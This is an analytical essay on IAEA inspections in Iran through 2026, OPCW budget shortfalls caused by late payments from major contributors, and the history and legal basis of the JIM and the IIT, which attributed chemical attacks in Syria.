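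The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The law cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

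Access then partly recovered. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections at all declared facilities. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

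The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time. Two days earlier, Grossi had advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. A memorandum between the two governments in June briefly raised hopes, but fighting soon resumed. Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

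On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to three, with eight abstentions. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. Support on the Board had grown by four votes since June 2025, and inspectors had lost access to almost everything over the same period. Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any action by the Council.

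Iran's ambassador to the IAEA set out Iran's legal defence on the day of the vote. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", citing the treaty law rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. He also said that the agency had suspended inspections first, by withdrawing its staff "unilaterally".

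The last point is misleading. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors stopped work for safety reasons in June 2025 with Iran's agreement. The host state still has a duty to let inspectors return after a wartime evacuation.

Najafi's main argument is reasonable for wrecked buildings that might be bombed again, but it does not explain Iran's other refusals. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities, of which 13 were not damaged in June 2025. Three of those 13 are units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the only site that inspectors have visited since February 2026. Damage to a plant also does not prevent Iran from writing the required report on what happened to its uranium.

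### Accusations of spying and leaks

In June 2025 Iranian media published documents supposedly obtained from Israel. They presented these as proof that Grossi coordinated with Israel and that the agency had passed on the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Nobody outside Iran is known to have authenticated the documents. After the war *Kayhan*, a hardline Tehran newspaper, called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli spy. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against him. Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that his government was threatening Grossi or the inspectors.

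Iran had firmer evidence for a smaller complaint, that inspectors had taken documents they should have left on site. After inspecting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, they took some pages of Iran's design information to Vienna. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran that it regretted the oversight. In August Iran withdrew its approval of the two inspectors involved. The agency called the withdrawal unjustified because nothing in the pages compromised the plant's security, although they partly described its interior.

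The mistake was probably innocent, because spies could have copied the pages and would have had little reason to take the originals. But the United States had since bombed Fordow, and Iran had only the agency's word that the pages were harmless, when the agency was judging its own staff. An outside reviewer allowed to see the pages could have given Iran a more credible answer, or told the agency it was wrong.

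Some critics also accused Grossi of helping to cause the war. Al Majalla's *Rafael Grossi* reports the argument that his May 2025 assessment helped Israel justify its attack politically. The timing was damaging, as Israel struck the day after the Board's vote. But the Board had requested the assessment, and a campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. Grossi had also said that the agency had not concluded that Iran was building a weapon. A secretariat cannot stop governments from using accurate findings to justify actions it never recommended, and it would be of little use if it withheld findings for that reason.

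Iran's complaint about the agency's language has more merit. When Iran removed the inspectors in 2023, Grossi wrote that he "strongly" condemned the decision. When Israel attacked in June 2025, he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and recalled resolutions under which such attacks violate international law. His position on the principle was clear, but he used harsher words about losing a few inspectors than about bombing that stopped inspections completely. His later campaign for UN Secretary-General made this contrast harder to defend.

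Iran can also fear leaks without believing that anyone at the agency is a spy. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's enriched uranium in his quarterly reports. Those reports go to member states, including the United States, and rarely stay confidential. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes one that the agency circulated on 13 November 2026 and the AP saw the same day. If Iran declared where its uranium was, the governments that had twice bombed its nuclear sites could soon find out.

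This suggests a narrower kind of report. Inspectors could check and seal the containers, then tell the Board whether the quantities matched Iran's records without revealing where the containers were. Iran would still not be entitled to hide the material, because a state secretly making weapons would also hide it. In August 2025 the agency offered to discuss inspection methods that took account of Iran's security concerns. The Board's request for locations made such a compromise harder.

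The United States recently gave Iran another reason for suspicion by offering up to $20 million for information about the Iranian nuclear programme. Iran responded by writing to the agency to stress the need for confidentiality. Inspectors are among the few foreigners who might have such information. Their duty of secrecy forbids them to sell it, but Iran cannot check that all of them comply.

### Access in December 2026

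Bushehr remains the only site open to inspectors, who visited from 1 to 3 June and again from 12 to 15 September. Grossi told the Board in November that his staff had inspected no other site in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Bushehr is also one of the less informative places to inspect. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, far below weapons grade. The larger concern is Iran's uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the first attacks began, and Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not checked this stockpile since before June 2025.

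The agency cannot say how much of this uranium survives or where it is. It also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel first attacked. Commercial satellite images are now its main substitute for visits. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

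Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks. It also promised to resume full safeguards once "the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

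If inspectors return, they will have to use damaged centrifuge halls and incomplete records to work out what happened to the uranium while they were away. This will require enrichment experts like those Iran removed in 2023, and Iran can still refuse them under the safeguards agreement.

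## Who pays the inspectors: the OPCW budget for 2026 and 2027

A large contributor that stops paying can halt an organisation's inspections everywhere, whereas Iran can only keep IAEA inspectors out of Iran. On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, told members that the organisation was missing about a quarter of its budget for the year. She paused its operational work for December. The United States, the largest contributor, had not made its full payment for 2026, according to an email to staff quoted in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

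### The budget on paper

The Conference had adopted the budget a year earlier. It approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, of which €33.2 million was for verification, €47.5 million for administration, international cooperation and other costs, and €2.2 million for two special funds. Assessed contributions were to bring in €80.0 million.

Each member's share follows the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on national income, adjusted slightly because the OPCW and the UN have different members. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) sets the American share at 22 percent (€17.6 million) and the Chinese share at 20.2 percent (€16.2 million). Japan comes next with 7 percent. Russia pays 2.1 percent, less than Italy or South Korea, so it has little financial leverage. About 30 states pay the minimum of €800 each.

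### Why late money goes unspent

Members must pay within 30 days of the Director-General's request or by the first day of the year, whichever is later. The Conference authorises spending one calendar year at a time, and the Secretariat cannot safely commit money it may not receive. If a payment for 2026 arrives in 2027, the inspections it should have funded have not taken place and the authority to spend it has lapsed.

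The financial rules call such money a "cash surplus". The OPCW now avoids the term because it suggests that members paid too much, when most of the surplus has historically come from members paying late. The surplus was €6.9 million for 2022, mainly because of late payments (OPCW, 2024), and €3.4 million for 2023.

The 2023 surplus shows how long the delay can be. The OPCW reported the final figure in September 2025, and in November the Conference decided how to use the money. About half went to cybersecurity and building security, partly because demonstrators had forced their way into the headquarters in 2021. Some went to the general budget for 2027, so money due in early 2023 may pay for work four years later.

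The Secretariat can draw on a reserve called the Working Capital Fund until contributions arrive. Late payments forced it to withdraw €2.5 million in September 2019 (OPCW, 2019). The fund's target balance for 2026 and 2027 is €8 to 9 million, which would cover a little over five weeks of spending.

### When a large payer does not pay

The following table shows what the OPCW would lose if certain members paid nothing for 2026. It assumes a reserve of €8.5 million, the middle of the target range.

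| Non-payer | Missing money | Compared with the reserve | Compared with the verification budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €17.6 million | 2.1 times | 53% |
| China | €16.2 million | 1.9 times | 49% |
| Both | €33.8 million | 4 times | 102% |
| Japan | €5.6 million | 0.7 times | 17% |

The reserve could therefore cover the loss of any one contributor except the United States or China. The number of states in arrears, 32 when the Conference adopted the budget, is a poor measure of the financial risk, because all the states that pay the €800 minimum together contribute only about €25,000.

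The actual shortfall in November 2026 was close to the American example. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) reports Dallafior's figure of about €20 million in unpaid contributions for the year. Other members must have owed at least €2.4 million of that, even if the United States had paid nothing. Dallafior also warned that operations might stop from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

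The cuts would fall more heavily on fieldwork, because salaries and rent are hard to reduce mid-year, whereas missions are easy to postpone. A contributor that withholds a fifth of the budget could therefore stop much more than a fifth of the fieldwork.

### A penalty that works best on small states

Under the two-year limit on arrears, the United States could owe about €35 million at current rates, roughly four times the reserve, before it lost its OPCW vote. A state on the minimum contribution would lose its vote for owing €1,600, unless the Conference accepted that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. A large contributor can also pay just enough to stay below the limit.

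The CTBTO has a stricter rule. Its members lose their vote if they have not paid in full within 365 days of the request for payment, with a similar exception for hardship. This rule would be better for the OPCW, although its reserve would run out long before the year ended. A government that no longer cares about the organisation may also be willing to lose its vote.

Some members in arrears want to settle their debts. The agenda for the OPCW Council's October 2025 session included multi-year payment plans for some of them (OPCW (2025)). These plans help governments that are short of money, but not those that have decided not to pay.

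### Zero growth

Contributors can also restrict a secretariat without missing a payment, by refusing to let its budget grow. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) describes how, in the 1980s, the Geneva Group of large contributors began pressing for "zero real growth" across the UN system, meaning that budgets could rise only with inflation. The policy later became "zero nominal growth", which doesn't let budgets rise even with inflation. At 2.5 percent inflation, a frozen budget loses about 22 percent of its purchasing power in ten years.

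In 2021 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, complained that the OPCW had been losing purchasing power in this way for a decade. The Trench's *OPCW* also records that 102 states voted for that year's budget, 12 voted against it and 18 abstained.

Members owed the OPCW €59.6 million for 2001. Euro-area prices have since risen by roughly two-thirds, so that sum is equivalent to about €100 million today, compared with the €80 million assessed for 2026. The organisation needs less money for some tasks because the last declared stockpile was destroyed in 2023, but it still has to inspect industrial plants and carry out a large investigation in Syria.

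The 2026 budget pays for 210 inspections at industrial plants, down from the usual 241. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters* supported zero nominal growth but objected to the cut, arguing that the OPCW could afford all 241 within the same total. India may have been right, but a member can call for both a frozen budget and a full inspection programme without having to choose what the Secretariat should drop.

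### Why Syria depends on gifts

The Conference decided that voluntary contributions should remain the main funding for the Syria mission "insofar as sustainable". The mission began in 2013 as an emergency, and governments set up trust funds because the regular budget had no money for it. The regular budget has grown little or not at all since then, so moving the whole mission into it would have meant cutting other work or persuading every member to pay more. Voluntary funding also let states that opposed the investigations avoid helping to pay for most of them.

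The 2026 budget included a special fund for Syria for the first time. In the Republic of Korea's *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), its delegate welcomed the fund as a sign of collective commitment. The fund received €438,498, about 0.5% of the budget, all from the 2023 surplus. The Conference specified that the fund set no precedent.

Individual gifts can be similar in size. Spain gave €300,000 for the Syria missions in November 2026 (Alsaidi 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). Denmark gave more than €800,000 for the OPCW's work the same month (Sussex Harvard Information Bank, *OPCW institutional documents*). These sums are useful, but the Secretariat cannot plan several years of excavation and destruction around them.

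The money ran short as inspectors' access in Syria improved. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new Syrian government began to help inspectors deal with the chemical weapons he had left behind. In October 2026, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A month later, Dallafior's staff faced a possible pause in destroying banned munitions in Syria.

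### The IAEA's two largest payers

The IAEA also depends on the United States and China. They provide about 45 percent of its regular budget, or roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late. In November 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported a serious shortage of cash. The EU (2025) responded that all its members had paid in full.

The shortage had worsened by June 2026, when Grossi told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) adds that more than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors. Inspectors still visited Iran's Bushehr plant in September, but the Agency had spent months planning without knowing whether it would receive the money it needed.

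The IAEA pays for most of its safeguards work from the regular budget. This protects its independence better than the OPCW's arrangement for Syria, because donors do not choose country by country which inspections to fund. It still relies on governments for equipment, training and the cost-free experts described earlier, and it has made exceptions for urgent work.

Iran was the most important exception. In August 2015 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, told the Board that verifying the new nuclear deal would cost €9.2 million a year. Checks under the interim deal were costing €800,000 a month, and voluntary funds for them would run out within weeks. Governments gave enough for the checks to continue, and the Agency later moved part of the cost to its regular budget. But for a time the inspections the deal relied on depended on fundraising, much of it among governments that had negotiated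 against Iran.

### American conditions at the CTBTO

The United States has gone further at the CTBTO and put conditions on its assessed contribution. It signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections but continued to support the monitoring network. The Obama administration resumed full funding, but the defence authorisation law that Congress passed in 2017 again barred money for the CTBTO, except for the network and the analysis of its data.

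The United States has good reason to value the network, which helps it detect other countries' nuclear tests. On-site inspections would matter most if the treaty came into force, which many in Congress oppose. But if every member paid only for the parts it liked, there would be no common budget. A state that expected to be inspected could fund the conferences but refuse to pay for the inspectors.

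### Research on earmarked money

The political scientist Erin Graham argued in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that assessed contributions support collective government because members decide together how to spend a common pot. Earmarked gifts resemble a contract between one donor and the staff, and let the donor bypass the other members. *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), Graham's history of UN funding, traces how apparently modest rule changes helped move the UN from mandatory contributions towards earmarked gifts.

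*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) covers 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 at the World Bank and five other development bodies. Earmarked funding made projects less cost-effective and lowered their performance ratings, probably because each donor's reporting requirements take up staff time.

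Neither body of work shows that earmarked money changes an inspector's findings. Development projects differ greatly from weapons inspections, and donors may earmark money for projects that were already difficult. Graham's argument about control applies more directly. Donors to the Syria mission helped determine that Syria would be closely investigated for years, a large effect that didn't require influencing any laboratory result. There were excellent reasons to investigate Syria, but a secretariat that depends on donations will find it much harder to investigate a country whose allies are the secretariat's main donors.

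### Are the payers entitled to more say?

Large contributors can reasonably complain that their voting power does not reflect what they pay. The United States pays 22,000 times as much as the smallest OPCW members but has the same single vote in the Conference. Members that pay very little could in theory vote for expensive programmes that others would pay for. Withholding money is one of the few forms of influence that grow with a state's contribution.

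In 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum amendment, which would have cut the American share of UN budgets to 20 percent unless states' votes on budget matters were weighted by what they paid. The General Assembly responded the next year by agreeing to seek consensus on the budget in committee, which gave large contributors much more influence over the total without formally changing any state's vote.

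Member states should be able to question costs, read audits and argue over the total before the Conference adopts the budget. After that, they should pay "in full, and without conditions", as the OPCW budget decision puts it. Withholding money later puts pressure on every part of the organisation, including investigations that the state withholding it has no right to direct.

Since the 1980s the United States has routinely paid many international organisations late in the calendar year because of how it schedules its own budget, so a late payment is not necessarily an attempt at pressure. There is no public evidence that either large payer withheld money in 2026 to change a finding, although *Pearls and Irritations* calls the delays at the IAEA "bullying behaviour". Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department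 itself had credited the two affected agencies with directly advancing US national security.

The secretariat's dependence on its contributors matters more than their motives. A Director-General who has just had to pause operations already knows what an angry contributor could do, even without a threat like the one Bustani reported in 2002.

### Testing the remedies

A lower cap on any one share would reduce the dependence. The UN has limited the largest share to 22 percent since 2001, at American insistence. If the OPCW lowered its cap to 10 percent, no member could withhold more than €8 million a year, which a full reserve could cover. But the other 191 members would have to pay about 38 percent more, including Japan, which would owe €7.8 million. They are unlikely to accept that just so the two largest economies can pay less.

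Early and multi-year payments would be easier to arrange. Japan, Germany, Britain and France together owe about €16.5 million a year. If they had paid their 2027 contributions in November 2026, they could have filled most of the gap. But this would have moved the shortfall into 2027 unless the missing money arrived that year.

An endowment would give the strongest protection, but governments that insist on zero growth will not fund one. To cover the €33.2 million verification budget from a 3 percent return after inflation, the OPCW would need about €1.1 billion, which is nearly 14 years of assessed contributions from all its members.

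User fees work well for some organisations. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets more than 90 percent of its income from fees, mostly for international patent and trademark applications, but its customers want the service, and few companies or governments want to buy an inspection. The OPCW already charges states that hold chemical weapons for verifying that the weapons are destroyed, but it expected only about €250,000 from this in 2026, and some states have not paid their bills. UNSCOM's share of Iraqi oil revenue was more reliable because the UN controlled the money before Iraq received it, but few states would accept this arrangement unless they had just lost a war.

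A larger reserve is the most practical remedy. Grossi has proposed one for the IAEA, and the EU acknowledged that repeated cash shortages had shown the risk. The OPCW would need to add about €9 million to its reserve to cover a full year without the American contribution. This would give the Director-General a year, instead of five weeks, to find other money. It would not protect the OPCW against a longer refusal to pay, and a large contributor might feel freer to pay late if it knew inspections would continue.

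Members could also build up such a reserve without raising anyone's contribution. The surpluses for 2022 and 2023 came to €10.3 million, slightly more than the reserve would have required, though members would have had to find other money for the security repairs and other work that these surpluses funded. Under a standing rule, late payments could go into the reserve until it matches the largest contribution. Money that arrived late one year would then protect inspectors if members fell behind on payments the next year.

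## Naming the perpetrators in Syria: a mandate that lapsed and one that lasted

An investigation can lose its legal authority as well as its funding. The body that named the users of chemical weapons in Syria had to close on 17 November 2017 because Russia had vetoed three attempts to extend its mandate. Seven months later, the OPCW's members gave their own Secretariat the same task with no end date. The Secretariat's investigators published their fifth report in January 2026.

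### Whether, but not by whom

Since 2014 an OPCW team called the Fact-Finding Mission has investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria. It worked by agreement with the Syrian government. Anthony (2020) explains in *Strengthening Global Regimes* that the team could decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe an attack had happened, and could identify the chemical, but could not say who was responsible.

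This limit made political sense, because President Bashar al-Assad's government would hardly have agreed to admit investigators who could accuse it. Under it, the team could report that witnesses to several chlorine attacks described helicopters, which only government forces flew, but could not draw the obvious conclusion that those forces were responsible.

On 7 August 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" those who had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. The resolution also required Syria to give the JIM full access to places, people and materials.

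A panel of three led the JIM. Its head, first Virginia Gamba of Argentina and from 2017 Edmond Mulet of Guatemala, had overall responsibility, while the other two oversaw political matters and the investigations. The JIM could investigate only attacks in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical use was at least likely. Its staff reviewed the Mission's evidence, interviewed more witnesses and commissioned work from outside laboratories. They graded the evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient, and named a party only if the evidence was at least sufficient.

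The JIM held Syrian government forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also found that the Islamic State group had used sulphur mustard in two places.

Each mandate lasted a year, and in 2016 the Council did not agree on a full renewal until November. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, ambassadors recalled a year later that experienced staff had left as a result. Uruguay's ambassador said that the JIM had been unable to operate for six months and that its employees needed to know whether they would still have jobs in a month. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, replied that sympathy for the staff and their families was not a matter for the Council.

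### Three vetoes in 2017

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Extend for a year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Extend for a year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Extend for a year and change the methods (Bolivia, with Russia and China) | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November | Extend for 30 days (Japan) | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

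The first veto came two days before the JIM's report on Khan Shaykhun was due. Nebenzia had asked the Council to wait until 7 November so that members could read and discuss the report before deciding on the extension. He said Russia would accept clear proof of guilt. The Council rejected the delay by eight votes to four, with three abstentions. Matthew Rycroft, the British ambassador, called it cynical to link the mandate to the report.

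Governments often review a body's work before they extend its mandate, so Nebenzia's request was not absurd. But investigators have a strong reason to soften a finding if they know that states will read it before deciding whether to renew their jobs. On 26 October the JIM nevertheless blamed Syria for the sarin attack, and three weeks later Russia vetoed two more extensions.

Russia voted to renew the JIM's mandate in November 2016, even though the JIM had already blamed Syrian forces for the three chlorine attacks. The sarin finding was more awkward for Russia because it implied that Syria had kept part of a stockpile whose removal Russia had helped to arrange in 2013.

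Russia's stated objections were to the JIM's methods. Kalamanov (2018), its delegate to the OPCW, complained in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that the JIM had investigated from a distance, ignored the treaty's standards for collecting and storing evidence, and trusted biased accounts from the opposition while disregarding information from the Syrian authorities. Egypt, which voted for two of the three vetoed drafts, also wanted visits to the sites and faster collection of samples.

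Mulet defended the work before the Council, saying that the evidence was credible and reliable and that his staff had taken care to make their methods scientifically sound, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. Part of the evidence on Khan Shaykhun was chemical. Impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. This finding did not depend on the honesty of opposition witnesses, but it did depend on the samples being genuine. Some hospital records showed patients arriving before the attack, and the JIM left at least this anomaly unresolved.

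These were reasonable grounds for improving the JIM but weak grounds for closing it. Japan's draft would have kept it open for 30 days while the UN Secretary-General proposed changes to its structure and methods. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador, said this provision was virtually the same as one Russia had proposed the day before. Nebenzia answered that the Secretary-General could not reflect the views of members who were "diametrically opposed" (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2017).

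He also blamed the Western powers for ending the JIM, because three permanent members had voted against Bolivia's draft. But those votes were not decisive, since the draft received only four of the nine votes it needed (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*).

### The decision of June 2018

According to the German research institute SWP, Russia later proposed a new investigative body with a remit beyond Syria, but Western governments did not support it. They turned instead to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 29 May 2018, eleven governments asked for a special session of the Conference.

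On 27 June, the Conference rejected five amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, and then adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24, as OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted 26 abstentions. As in the vote to remove Bustani, the result depended on the Conference's rule that abstentions don't count. If they had counted, the draft would have needed 88 votes to pass.

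OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The mandate covered attacks in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not issued a report. The Secretariat had to report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, but the Conference set no expiry date for the mandate. Outside Syria, the Director-General could provide experts to help identify attackers only if the state where the attack happened asked for them.

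The Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019. Its planned size was ten specialists, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-backed move to curb powers of chemical weapons watchdog fails*.

### Did the Conference exceed its powers?

After the vote, Kalamanov told delegates that no part of the OPCW could assign blame for a violation unless members first amended the treaty. He also claimed that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states.

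Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW’s Conference of States Parties*, makes a more careful version of the argument:

- An international organisation has only the powers that its members delegated to it, and a properly conducted vote cannot create new ones.
- OPCW verification is about whether a state possesses chemical weapons. Finding out who used them in a war is a different task.
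- Under the treaty, the Secretariat must take unresolved doubts about compliance to the Council. The 2018 decision sent such questions back down to the Secretariat.
- The Conference gave the Secretariat a "blank cheque", with no safeguard in case its findings were wrong.

He only partly accepts the claim about the Security Council. In his view, the Council has no monopoly on establishing responsibility, because doing so is not itself coercion. But he doubts that investigators could establish it without the Council's power to compel cooperation.

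The Conference's supporters had a good legal answer. Article VIII lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope and review compliance, and it requires the Secretariat to carry out functions the Conference delegates to it. The decision also cited a paragraph from Part XI of the Verification Annex, on investigations of alleged use, which requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. This weakens the argument that verification is only about possession. The objection still has some force because naming a commander or an air force unit goes further than tracing a chemical, and no international court has ruled on it.

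Russia's alternative, an amendment, was not realistic because a single negative vote defeats an amendment under Article XV. Syria could therefore have blocked an investigation of its own forces.

India, which also voted against the decision, raised a separate concern that would remain even if the Conference acted lawfully. It feared that the decision would give the Director-General, "as an individual, unprecedented and unchecked powers", which one side could exploit. The Council can decline to act on an IIT report, but no one outside the Secretariat has to check the evidence before the Director-General issues the report.

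### Attempts to stop the work through the budget

Opponents tried to limit the new powers at the Conference in November 2018. A Russian-backed draft lost by 82 votes to 30. Russia and Iran then insisted on a vote on the 2019 budget, which included money for the IIT. According to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*, members had never voted on an OPCW budget before, and this one passed by 99 votes to 27. With 99 votes in favour, opponents would have needed 50 to block it.

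Anthony notes that the team's funding remained contentious, and Russia tried again to block it in 2019 but failed. By 2021 only 12 states voted against the budget.

States must therefore still vote to fund a standing mandate, and a hostile bloc can use that vote much as Russia used the vote to renew the JIM. But blocking an OPCW budget takes more than a third of the votes cast, whereas a single permanent member can block a renewal in the Security Council.

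The dispute did harm the organisation in other ways. A conference to review the treaty ended in late 2018 without an agreed final document, partly because of disagreements over attribution (Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, called the IIT a step in the right direction that also had negative consequences. In October 2025, Russia's representative again told the Council that any attribution by the OPCW went beyond the treaty, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

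### How the team investigated Kafr Zeita

The IIT's fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow cylinder on a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. The cylinder burst and released chlorine, which injured 35 people whom the report names and affected dozens more. The helicopter had taken off from Hama airbase and operated under the control of the Tiger Forces. The OPCW blacked out the unit commander's name in the public version.

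The team reached this conclusion on "reasonable grounds", the standard that UN commissions of inquiry generally use. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The investigators reviewed over 15,600 files, assessed 53 witness statements and considered data from 13 samples.

The investigators began by listing the ways the incident could have happened, including two versions of the claim that the opposition had staged it. In one, someone released a chemical at the site and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. In the other, there was no chemical, and people acted out the symptoms for the camera. Chemists tested these claims by checking the cylinder's paint and brass valve for signs of chlorine exposure. Experts also simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to work out how the cylinder could have reached the place where it was found.

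To guard against bias, the IIT hired nine outside experts and specialists from three regions. None had worked on the incident before, so none had an earlier opinion to defend. The IIT also drew its own personnel from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. These precautions make it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one bloc, though they do not guarantee impartiality.

The investigation ran from March 2024 to December 2025, and for the first nine months Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria. After his fall the new authorities promised full access, and in September 2025 they handed over documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

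The evidence still has weaknesses. Security and logistical problems kept the investigators from visiting Kafr Zeita, and they judged that a visit so long after the attack would have added little. The OPCW received the cylinder more than six months after the attack, so its custody record cannot cover that period. The new government also has an interest in blaming the old one, so the team has to test its documents as carefully as it tested Assad's denials. The team will have many more documents to test. Syria's state news agency reported the latest delivery in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

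The IIT establishes facts and does not rule on whether a state has breached the treaty or a person has committed a crime. This distinction makes little difference to the finding itself, since a state that drops chlorine on people has clearly broken the treaty, but it leaves the consequences to governments. After the team's first report, the Council condemned Syria in July 2020 by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions (The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*), which was one vote more than it needed. The Conference took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, and the OPCW restored them in July 2026, according to AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026).

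### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN's third way to investigate is the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed in 1988. Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can send a team. The authority does not expire, and no state can veto an investigation. But the Mechanism has no inspectors of its own and relies on rosters of experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance.

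Its best-known investigation took place in Syria in 2013, before Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty. Syria asked for an inquiry in March, but talks over its scope and access delayed the team's arrival until 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus. The team, which included OPCW and World Health Organization staff, confirmed within four weeks that sarin had been used. It had no mandate to say who was responsible, but it published flight paths for some of the rockets, and outside analysts used these to argue that government forces had fired them.

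| | JIM | IIT | Secretary-General's Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Security Council, one year at a time | OPCW Conference, no expiry date | General Assembly, no expiry date |
| Can name perpetrators | Yes | Yes | Not in its 2013 mandate |
| Investigators | Own staff | OPCW staff and outside experts | Experts from rosters, with help from other bodies |
| Access | Binding order from the Security Council | Treaty duty to cooperate, which Syria long ignored | Negotiated with the host state |

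A roster costs little between investigations and has no payroll for hostile states to cut. But its members have other jobs, often with governments, and may never have worked together. The 2013 team could move quickly largely because it was already in Damascus and could draw on the OPCW's trained inspectors. A roster therefore works best as a reserve for a permanent staff.

### Permanence and control

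The best argument for renewable mandates is that they make investigators answer for their methods. States that create a body for one crisis should be able to change or close it if it works badly. The yearly debates on the JIM exposed real weaknesses, but a renewal vote is a crude way to correct them because it threatens the whole body. The uncertainty also drives away experienced staff, even when the vote succeeds.

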